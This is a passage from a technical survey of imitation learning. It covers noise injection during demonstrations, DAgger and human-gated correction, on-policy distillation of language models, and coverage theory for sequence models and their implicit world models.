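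The experts in the previous section's two systems produced identical recordings, but a single disturbance can distinguish the systems. At $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, both experts choose $a_x = -0.6$, which keeps $x$ at zero. Adding 0.1 to that action leads to $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.2$ in both systems. In that state, the first expert chooses $a_x = -0.26$ and the second chooses $-0.03$. The clean recordings did not determine $k$, the copy's response to a deviation in $x$, but to match these actions, $k$ must be −1.4 in system 1 and 0.9 in system 2.

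The stored label must be the action the expert chose, without the added noise. If the dataset paired $x = 0$, $y = 1$ with the executed action of −0.5, a policy trained on it would learn the disturbance along with the correction. The careless expert on the two-state route produces data with this flaw, because the recordings contain returns to the route but also label some on-route states with the action *stray*. Under noise injection, the label is still *follow* at the step where the noise pushes the expert off the route.

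### Calculated corrections in driving

Researchers in automated driving first generated examples of recovery by calculation. Pomerleau's software shifted camera images sideways and adjusted the steering to match. At NVIDIA, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues applied the same idea with far more data in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their car had three cameras behind the windscreen, so the left and right ones recorded the view from off-centre positions. For other shifts, and for all rotations, software transformed the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, and larger shifts distort them more.

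The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. The researchers drew the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. On a typical local trip, the trained car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The researchers did not report results for a network trained without the altered images, so this figure doesn't show how much the images contributed. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version with the cameras on a roof rack, which made their calibration more consistent.

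Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did make this comparison in *ChauffeurNet*. Their network, developed at Waymo, receives a top-down drawing of the road and traffic instead of camera images, so software can redraw the scene for any position of the car. They kept the start and end of a recorded path fixed, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the three points. They gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones to keep the network from learning to swerve.

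In 20 simulated approaches to a bend, the car started off-centre and pointing in the wrong direction. A network trained on about 60 days of unaltered driving never recovered. When altered paths were added to its training data, it recovered in the half of the tests with lower starting speeds. Two further versions, which also penalised collisions and leaving the road and put less weight on imitation, recovered every time. The final version drove much better than the first network, but predicted the human path less accurately on unaltered held-out recordings.

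These methods need a formula for the right action and a way to produce the matching observation. Geometry provides both for a car that has drifted within its lane. For a humanoid robot about to fall, there may be no such formula, but an expert controlling the robot will show what to do.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, studied how large the injected noise should be and which directions it should take. Ideally, the disturbed expert would visit the same states as the finished learner, but the finished learner depends on data that nobody has recorded yet. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) therefore works in rounds. It records demonstrations, trains a policy $\hat\pi$ on everything recorded so far, and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's on the recorded states:

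$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1H\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)^\top\right].$$

The next round uses Gaussian noise with covariance

$$\Sigma = \frac{e}{H\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma,$$

where $e$ is a guess at the finished policy's total squared error over an episode. If the policy's errors have four times the variance in one joint as in another, so does the noise. The guess $e$ only sets the overall size.

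A bound on covariate shift motivates this design. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own states differs from its total loss on the disturbed expert's states by at most

$$H\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the learner's episodes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each episode's probability under the learner and its probability under the disturbed expert. For a deterministic expert without noise, it is infinite if the learner can ever act differently. Gaussian noise makes it finite if the learner's actions are also slightly random. However, the two totals cannot differ by more than $H$, so the bound is informative only if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is below 2 for the whole episode, which is hard to meet when the episode has hundreds of steps.

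Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling. DART matched DAgger, which collects expert labels on the learner's own states, on all four robots. Plain cloning did worse on two of them, Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise lowered the expert's reward during recording by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert.

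Laskey and colleagues also tested DART with four people who taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations and then 30 more for each of three methods. The trained robot succeeded in 49% of attempts when the 30 additional demonstrations were also undisturbed. Noise with three times the measured covariance raised this to 79%, and noise with six times the covariance raised it to 72%. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human demonstrators, but the difference could also be due to chance.

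### Why undirected noise can be enough

DART shapes its noise to match a particular learner's errors. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary under certain conditions, and that one round of recording with equally strong noise in every direction of the action space can be enough. The conditions are:

- The dynamics are deterministic, and the dynamics, the expert's policy and the copy are all smooth.
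- The system is closed-loop stable under the expert, so the expert recovers from small disturbances. It need not be open-loop stable.
- Half of the recorded episodes are undisturbed. In the other half, the noise $\sigma z_t$ is spread evenly over a ball of radius $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is below a limit that depends on how smooth the dynamics and policies are.

Let $s_t, a_t$ be the copy's states and actions, and $s_t^E, a_t^E$ those of the undisturbed expert from the same starting state. Then

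$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\left\{1,\|s_t-s^E_t\|^2+\|a_t-a^E_t\|^2\right\}\right] \lesssim \frac{H}{\sigma^2}\;\mathbb E_{\text{mix}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\|^2\right],$$

where the average on the right is over the mixture of disturbed and undisturbed recordings, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants that depend on stability and smoothness. The factor grows in proportion to the horizon. With undisturbed recordings alone, every learner faces exponential growth on some problems that satisfy the first two conditions. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the bound, so the theorem favours the largest noise that smoothness allows.

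To see why undirected noise is sufficient, consider a small deviation $\delta_t$ from the expert's path. Near the path, it changes approximately as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (A_t + B_tK_t)\,\delta_t + B_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, $K_t$ describes how the expert's action responds to the state, and $\epsilon_t$ is a change to the expert's action. This change is the injected noise during recording and, when the copy acts, the difference between its action and the one the expert would choose in the same state. The dynamics therefore amplify or dampen injected noise and imitation errors in the same way.

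Suppose a robot hand can deviate sideways or vertically. When the expert controls the hand, 90% of a sideways deviation remains after one step, but only 10% of a vertical one. If the copy's action is always off by 1 millimetre in both directions, the error builds up to 10 millimetres sideways and 1.1 millimetres vertically. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre per step gives the recorded states a standard deviation of 2.3 millimetres sideways and 1.0 vertically. The recordings are therefore most informative about the expert's response in the direction where errors accumulate most.

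Noise also leaves some directions unexplored. Neither steering noise nor steering errors can lift a car off the road, so the copy doesn't need to know what the expert would do in mid-air. For this reason, the theorem doesn't require the persistent excitation that system identification relies on. In a nonlinear system, a deviation of size $\epsilon$ can move the state in directions that noise barely reaches, but only by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$, and smooth policies respond little to such a small change.

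The mixture includes undisturbed episodes because noise can push the recordings off the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves straight to a target point and stays there. If the action has many dimensions, random disturbances nearly all have a similar length, so the disturbed recordings form a shell around the target and almost never include the target. A copy can match the expert on the whole shell and still act wrongly at the target, but one undisturbed episode reveals the mistake. Without such episodes, the error bound contains an extra term that grows with $\sigma$, so the noise would have to be very small.

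### Comparisons with DART and DAgger

Zhang and colleagues tested this recipe on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, in 300-step episodes. DAgger and DART received the same total number of expert episodes, split into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, cloning matched both methods when the noise was strong enough. On Humanoid, simple noise was reliable, while DAgger suffered from the learner's poor early control of the robot and DART from overly aggressive noise shaping.

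This seems to conflict with the results of Laskey and colleagues, who found that equally strong noise in all directions worked badly and produced unsafe policies. But their noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each of Humanoid's 17 controls, about 16 times the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used on that robot. It may have failed because it was too strong, not because it was undirected. DAgger's weaker result on Humanoid may also depend on the number of rounds. Laskey and colleagues retrained the policy after each of 200 demonstrations, and DAgger did much worse when they retrained less often.

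On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues also compared the two ways of labelling with $\sigma = 1$, which changes each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Storing the disturbed actions as labels ruined performance, while storing the expert's choices improved it. The proportion of undisturbed episodes mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones. This fits a more detailed version of the bound, where the error on undisturbed recordings dominates and the factor $H$ disappears, given mild extra assumptions and enough data.

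### Choosing the amount of noise

If the noise is very weak, the disturbed states are almost identical to the expert's usual ones, and the learner's fitting error hides the small differences between their labels. If it is too strong, the expert may not recover. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues limited the noise so that, despite falls, the number of recorded steps would stay above about 80% of the maximum. Falls in simulation only reduce the amount of data, but real falls can break the robot. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous machines. The smoothness assumption is also less reliable during contact, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a peg enters its hole.

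Even well-chosen noise only reaches states near the expert's path. In the earlier example of a car whose steering leaves 80% of a deviation after each step, noise of at most 1 centimetre per step never moves the car more than 5 centimetres off-centre, so no recording will show it half a metre away. Reaching that position would take disturbances of about 10 centimetres per step. With discrete actions, if software replaces 5% of the expert's choices with wrong ones, a state that can only be reached by five wrong actions in a row comes up about once in 3.2 million attempts.

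### Experts whose actions depend on the past

The theorem assumes an expert who responds only to the current state. In the furniture assembly task, Zeng and colleagues injected noise into demonstrations from a scripted expert with human-like pauses. They tried five noise levels and left between 60% and 90% of the episodes undisturbed. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, compared with typical movements of 25 millimetres. Moderate settings raised the success rate both when the policy executed one action at a time and when it executed eight or more. Too little noise, too much noise and too few undisturbed episodes all lowered it.

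Noise can hide what such an expert is trying to do. A policy that sees two successive camera frames, or the arm's velocity, can normally tell which way the expert is heading, but after a disturbance, part of that movement comes from the noise. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave the policy a single frame without velocity, so they did not measure how much harm this confusion would have done. Their expert also keeps track of which phase of the task it has reached. If noise pushes the arm back across the boundary between two phases, the expert continues with the later phase, so similar positions in the data have different labels.

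Adding noise also causes a problem for policies that predict several actions at once. The stored sequence contains the actions the expert chose, before noise was added, but each action after the first responds to a state that earlier noise helped to produce. The policy cannot predict that noise, so the later labels appear random. Zeng and colleagues found no clear sign that noise reduced the need to execute several actions between observations. They consider this test confounded, because the confusion between phases favours executing long sequences, while the mismatched labels favour short ones.

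### Recoveries without new demonstrations

Adding noise during a demonstration makes the machine laborious for people to control, and they have to record again if the noise was based on a wrong guess at the learner's final error. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) instead let the expert demonstrate undisturbed and add the noise afterwards. They estimate the learner's errors by comparing its predictions with recorded expert corrections and by running it in a simulator, where they steer it towards the expert's path. They then place the robot at disturbed positions around that path and generate movements that lead back. In two simulated tasks of reaching through narrow spaces, the method matched the best noise level found by trying several. The expert was a planning algorithm, so the experiments did not measure how much effort the method saves people.

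Altering a recorded state and keeping its old label does not show how to recover from a deviation. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses such altered states to broaden the observations but notes that they contain no corrective actions. In the example with two systems, they would teach the imitating policy to ignore $x$, which means $k = 0$. A deviation would then grow by 40% per step in system 1.

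Park and Lee (2026) avoid this in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* They alter the recorded position of a robot arm and train the policy to predict a sequence of actions from there. Only the later part of the sequence has to match the demonstration, so the first part can bring the arm back. Across 51 simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate for several types of policy. The method suits arms whose controllers can move them to any nearby commanded position. It provides no examples of what to do when an object has slipped or fallen, because the altered recording still shows the object where the expert had it.

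## Asking the expert to label the learner's own mistakes

Injecting noise requires a guess, made in advance, about where the learner will go wrong. In *interactive correction*, the learner acts first and the expert labels the states it reaches. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, does this in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
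2. Run the current policy and store every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In this simple version, the expert's answers only go into the dataset, and the learner's own actions determine which states the episode visits. Keeping the earlier data matters because a policy that has stopped making a mistake no longer visits the states that follow it, so new data alone would contain fewer and fewer examples of how to recover.

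Suppose that, on the two-state route with a way back, a cloned policy strays on 0.1% of on-route steps and then stays off-route. Another hundred expert episodes of 100 steps would add no off-route examples. A hundred episodes driven by the cloned policy contain about 490 off-route steps, spread over nine or ten episodes, and the expert labels all of them *follow*. A policy trained with these labels can therefore return right after a mistake. Even if it strays as often as before, the expected number of off-route steps per episode falls from 4.9 to 0.1.

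### Why one of the policies must be good

Each new policy can reach new states and make new mistakes there, so it isn't obvious that the rounds ever lead to a good policy. The proof uses online learning, in which a learner makes a choice in every round and only then finds out how that round scores it. Here the choice in round $n$ is a policy $\pi_n$. The loss $\ell_n(\pi)$ is the rate at which a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on the states that $\pi_n$ visited. After $N$ rounds, the average *regret* is

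$$\gamma_N = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \ell_n(\pi_n) - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \ell_n(\pi),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the visited states together.

The term $\ell_n(\pi_n)$ is the error rate of $\pi_n$ on *its own* states, which behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. These rates average $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, so at least one policy has a rate no higher than that. If $u$ bounds the cost of one wrong action when the expert acts from then on, the earlier recoverability bound gives, for this policy,

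$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le uH(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N).$$

DAgger keeps the regret low by choosing the policy that best fits all the data so far. Each round changes the dataset less than the one before (round 100 adds only 1% of the data), so the best-fitting policy hardly changes in later rounds. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards around a single minimum, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. After about $uH$ rounds, its contribution is only a constant. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this rate does not apply to it.

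The guarantee is weak if no policy in the class can match the expert on all the collected states, because $\varepsilon_N$ is then large. It is also weak if mistakes are irreversible. On the route without a way back, the expert can still label off-route states, but no action returns the learner to the route. In that case $u = H$, so an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a loss of 10, the same as in the quadratic bound for cloning.

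### Racing, platform-game and handwriting experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering labels, and a linear controller learned to steer from small images of the game. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier iterative method that mixes policies at random still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

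In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to one. DAgger's player got stuck there too, but the expert labeled those situations and the player learned to get out. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, it covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long.

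Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert take control at random steps, with a probability that halved every round. This raised the distance slightly, to 3,030, perhaps because the early data contained fewer repeats of Mario standing at the same obstacle. When the probability fell by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower.

In the third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous answer to help identify the next letter. It identified 82% of letters correctly without the previous answer, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, plausibly because a wrong answer changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next letter the same.

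### Letting a person take over

A planning algorithm can label any number of states consistently, but people find this harder, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* (2018). A driver normally adjusts the steering by feeling how the car responds. If the learner is in control, the driver's steering has no effect, and if control switches at random, the car seems to respond late. Drivers may then overcorrect, and the dataset stores the overcorrections as expert labels. Running a half-trained policy on a real road is also dangerous.

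In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, then the person takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the dataset. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a road with parked cars to steer around. They started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated learning reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the steering had made the labels worse.

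DAgger's guarantee does not apply directly to this version, because the learner gets no labels for states in which the person saw no need to step in, so small errors there remain uncorrected. The method also needs someone who can recognise danger and react in time.

Robotics researchers now use human gating widely. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to a clothes-folding robot and uses the rate of takeovers, which falls as the policy improves, to help decide whether to collect more corrections, though that rate also depends on how strict the operator is. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, combines takeovers from several robots to train one shared policy. The policy predicts sequences of actions, and training uses only sequences that a person controlled throughout, since people often hesitate or jerk the controls when they take over. *BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids the abrupt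 switch by blending the person's corrections with the policy's actions.

*Robot-gated* methods use software to decide when to call for help, so that a person doesn't have to watch the robot all the time. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists triggers such as safety classifiers, disagreement between several copies of the policy, and measures of how unfamiliar a state is. As with learned dynamics models, disagreement can miss errors that all the copies share. Robot-gated methods also need tuning for each task, according to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead uses a general-purpose model that estimates how far the task has progressed. If the estimate is wrong, help comes at the wrong time, but the corrections still come from a person.

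### Language models that continue their own text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the *prefix*, the text so far. In standard training the prefix comes from reference text, but in use the model writes it. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. The prefix corresponds to the state and the next token to the action, so training on reference text is behaviour cloning. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) accordingly derives a worst-case error that grows with the square of the text's length.

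*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the remedies back to DAgger and to *scheduled sampling*, a method from 2015. Scheduled sampling replaces some reference tokens in the prefix with the model's own choices, more often as training goes on. The target is still the next token of the reference text, rather than an expert's label for the changed prefix. Suppose the reference is "They took the train home" and the model writes "went" instead of "took". The target after "They went" is still "the", although a competent writer would continue with "home" or "by".

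*On-policy distillation* supplies the missing expert. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token, given the student's own prefix. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by an AI company, names DAgger as an inspiration. The student minimises the average of

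$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$$

over the tokens it writes, a measure called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.005 gets a penalty of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is zero. Unlike DAgger, the method trains on new samples each time instead of accumulating a dataset.

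In one of the article's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading steps but not the final wrong answer, which followed predictably from those steps. A teacher's score on a bad prefix can therefore reward continuing the mistake instead of correcting it.

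Results for the 8-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3 family, as Thinking Machines Lab quotes them, show why the method has become popular. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
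| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab started from a student that had learned from 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, reaching the same score with teacher-written text would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The initial training on the teacher's text still matters because the teacher can only score what the student writes, so on-policy distillation cannot reinforce a useful step that the student never produces.

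DAgger assumes an expert who knows what to do in every state, but a teacher model may rarely have seen prefixes like the student's. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue the student's prefixes before distillation. With three teacher-student pairs, this gave the students higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks than ordinary on-policy distillation did.

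A model can also be its own teacher if it is given the solution when it teaches. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that training this way lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms across five models that reason at length before answering. This may be because a teacher that knows the solution behaves in ways that a student without it cannot usefully copy.

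### Is interaction necessary?

These gains do not prove that exposure bias was the problem, because on-policy distillation also changes the loss function and gives the student more feedback on each answer. In theory, the case for interaction is also weaker than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares its bound for log-loss cloning with DAgger's guarantee under the same assumptions (realizability, a deterministic expert and parameters shared by all steps). For $n$ episodes with total rewards of at most $R$, the bounds are of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$ for cloning and $uH\log|\Pi|/n$ for DAgger. If $R = H$, DAgger's guarantee is better only if $u$ is well below 1. The paper also proves that every learner, interactive or not, has a loss of at least order $H/n$ on some problem with two states, two actions and $u = 1$.

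Asking the expert may not help. Suppose, for example, that each episode has a $1/n$ chance of being foggy throughout, and that driving in fog requires a different action. There is about a 37% chance that $n$ episodes include no fog, whether the expert or the learner is driving. The learner then has to guess what to do in fog, and if it guesses wrong, it loses a reward at every step of a foggy episode.

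Foster, Block and Misra also identify cases in which interaction helps. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, DAgger's bound becomes $u\log|\Pi|/n$ up to logarithmic factors, with $u$ in place of $R$. For a 100-step task with $R = 100$ and $u = 1$, that makes the bound a hundred times smaller. This is compatible with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, under which asking the expert does not help in the worst case. In that case, one mistake could ruin the rest of the task.

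In another example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the right second action makes up for any first one. An interactive learner can ignore the rule and learn only the correction, while a learner that has only recordings must imitate the first action well, which can take arbitrarily many recordings. Interaction can also help if the expert's label in some state it never visits would reveal its whole policy. DAgger does not look for such states, so exploiting them requires a method that explores deliberately.

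The comparison also depends on whether one counts episodes or labelled states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their variant of DAgger asks about one state per round and updates the policy immediately, whereas labelling a whole episode can produce many labels for a mistake that one label might have corrected. Its guarantee is better than cloning's as long as an interactive label costs less than about $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one. On the 100-step route with a way back, $R/u$ is 100. The advantage was much smaller in experiments with four simulated robots, where the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels but gained less on the easier ones.

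Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the role of realizability in language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They trained experts by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, then trained students from the same base model, so the students could certainly represent the expert. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning the expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. When the training answers came from a source the student could not represent, cloning fell well short.

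Zhang, Gai and colleagues explain the difference between learning from recordings and learning interactively with a coverage ratio that matters even for a single decision. Suppose an expert nearly always solves a problem by a short argument that the student cannot reproduce, and uses a longer method within the student's reach once in 1,000 answers. The best policy available to the student then has a coverage ratio of 1,000 on the expert's data, while the expert's own ratio is 1. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to this ratio. An interactive student can write out the longer method itself and learn how probable the expert finds it.

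The expert's labels help only if the expert prefers the better of the student's possible answers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter teachers to train the same student, which initially scored 25.0% on two years of AIME problems. One teacher raised the score to 32.8%, and the other raised it to only 27.1%.

Interaction also doesn't remove every problem caused by a limited learner. The growing error factor that Rohatgi and colleagues found for methods with a separate loss for each step applies to interactive versions of those methods too. Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether other kinds of interaction can avoid it. The comparison by Foster, Block and Misra relies on exact agreement with the expert, so it is not very informative for continuous actions, where Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues showed that injected noise can sometimes replace repeated interaction.

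The theoretical comparisons measure average return, and a cloned policy can match DAgger on that measure without having learned anything about states off the expert's path. DAgger's data include such states, but only those its own policies reached, so it too would have no labels for a stretch of roadside that none of them had driven on.

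## How coverage theory applies to sequence prediction

Imitation theory applies to sequence models almost unchanged, except that "state" can now mean two things. As before, the prefix is the state and the next token is the action. In Rohatgi and colleagues' formal version, each transition appends the chosen token to the prefix, and next-token training is behaviour cloning with log loss. The log-loss guarantee therefore applies to the model's own continuations of prompts like those in training.

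The tokens often describe a world with its own state. A list of turns determines which junction a taxi reaches, and a list of chess moves determines the position on the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents such worlds as deterministic finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that takes the current state and a token, then either gives the next state or rejects the token as invalid. The state is hidden only in that the recordings don't name it. The complete prefix determines it, whereas a robot's last few camera images may not determine where the robot is.

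| | Prefix as the state | Hidden state as the state |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "east, south, south" | the junction where this route ends |
| Effect of an action | appends a token, as everyone knows in advance | leads to another junction, according to a map the model never sees |
| Ways to reach a given state | one | usually many |
| Returning to an earlier state | impossible | often possible |

### Coverage of prefixes and of hidden states

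Suppose every recorded driver starts at the north-west corner of a city of square blocks and makes 20 moves, each east or south with probability 1/2. The drivers can take about a million routes, but these end at only 21 junctions. In 10,000 recordings, any particular route has about a 1% chance of appearing, so nearly every long prefix of a new trip is missing from the recordings. But 15 of the 21 final junctions appear more than ten times each on average, and the middle one appears about 1,760 times.

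The concentrability coefficient shows the same contrast. With prefixes as states, the ratio between a policy $\pi$ and the recorded policy $\pi_D$ is a product over all tokens so far:

$$\frac{d^\pi(x_{1:t},\,x_{t+1})}{\mu(x_{1:t},\,x_{t+1})} = \prod_{k=1}^{t+1}\frac{\pi(x_k\mid x_{1:k-1})}{\pi_D(x_k\mid x_{1:k-1})}.$$

This product is an episode's importance sampling weight, so covering prefixes is as hard as covering whole episodes. For a policy that alternates between east and south, the coefficient is $2^{20}$ (about a million) over prefixes and about 11 over junctions.

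The smaller number is relevant only if the model's errors depend on the junction and not on the route that led there. Let $e(x,a)$ be the error on token $a$ after prefix $x$, and suppose it is the same for all prefixes that lead to the same hidden state $q$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[e] = \sum_{q,a} d^\pi(q,a)\,e(q,a) \;\le\; \max_{q,a}\frac{d^\pi(q,a)}{\mu(q,a)}\;\mathbb E_\mu[e].$$

An average error of 0.001 on the recordings then means an average error of at most about 0.011 under the alternating policy. If the errors can differ from prefix to prefix, the factor of 11 becomes a million, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

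Theorists can satisfy the condition by considering only functions that give equivalent states equal values. Jiang and Xie list the class of such functions among those that satisfy Bellman completeness, provided a correct grouping of the states is given. A transformer isn't given this grouping and can represent functions that treat every prefix separately, so whether it treats equivalent prefixes alike depends on its training.

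The hidden state also has to include everything that affects the correct output. The junction determines which streets a driver can take, but an expert's choice among them also depends on the destination.

### Two routes to the same junction

In a smaller example, a driver can reach junction J by going east and then south, or south and then east. From J, streets lead east and south. Many recorded trips go "east, south, east", and many others go "east, south, south". Every recorded trip that begins with south continues south, so the prefix "south, east" never appears. The data therefore cover J thoroughly without covering the second route to it.

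One model that fits the recordings perfectly might add up the blocks travelled, compute that "south, east" also leads to J, and predict the same two streets. Another that fits them equally well might look up each prefix separately and choose an arbitrary direction after a prefix that isn't in the recordings.

The recordings also fit two different cities. In one, the routes meet at J. In the other, the second route crosses a viaduct to a junction with a single exit to the north. The model that adds up blocks is right only in the first city. Treating the two prefixes alike therefore assumes that the routes meet, which is reasonable if the city's other streets form a regular grid.

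Data can supply evidence for this assumption. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) call two input fragments functionally equivalent if the data contain both in at least $k$ shared contexts and the outcomes always agree. In the map example, a trip "south, east, east" would be a first piece of such evidence, because "east, south" also appears before "east". A learner could then infer that "south, east, south" is possible too. Chang, Park and colleagues define "coverage" as all inputs that a learner can reach from recorded ones by swapping equivalent fragments.

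One test of this idea used a task with three input tokens, each with 50 possible values. A random table mapped the first two tokens to a hidden intermediate value, and a second table mapped that value and the third token to the answer. With 5,000 training examples, one shared context per swap was enough for coverage to include every test question built from familiar parts. But even with 10,000 examples, a transformer learned questions supported by few shared contexts much later than questions supported by many. It stayed at chance, 1 in 50, on questions outside coverage. It needed about 20,000 examples to reach near-perfect accuracy on the questions built from familiar parts.

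Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner relying only on such swaps needs about $n^{2.5-0.5/k}$ examples for $n$ possible token values, up to logarithmic factors. For $k=2$ the predicted exponent is 2.25, and they measured 2.26. Making the model about 20 times larger did not noticeably change the measured exponent.

Inside the transformer, inputs with the same intermediate value had similar activations, and they were more similar when the data contained more evidence that the inputs were equivalent. When the second token also affected the answer directly, the model instead formed separate groups for each value of that token. After extremely long training on most of the possible combinations, it answered 96% of test questions correctly but still had no common encoding of the intermediate value.

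Expert driving can create a similar ambiguity. Suppose all streets are two-way and the expert never turns back. A car that reaches J from the west will not leave to the west, but one that arrives from the north might. A model that imitates this driver well should therefore predict different turns after the two routes, even though the same streets are open.

### Three claims about what a model has learned

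The statement that a sequence model "has learned the map" can mean at least three things:

1. Its outputs are right after unfamiliar sequences. In the strictest version, the model is *sound*, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, define as never producing an invalid next step after any valid sequence that has a valid continuation.
2. Its outputs are consistent across prefixes that reach the same hidden state.
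3. The network encodes the hidden state internally, and this encoding drives the outputs.

A model can produce only valid outputs and still treat two prefixes that lead to the same place inconsistently. For example, it might always output "east" after one route to J and "south" after the other.

A model can also make consistent predictions without representing the state. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives each column probability 1/7 after every sequence is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't distinguish between any two positions. With columns 1,000 discs high, its next move is valid in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether a model accepts the same continuations after prefixes that reach the same state, and whether it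 finds continuations that distinguish different states. The distinguishing continuations may have to be many tokens long, since different states can allow the same next moves.

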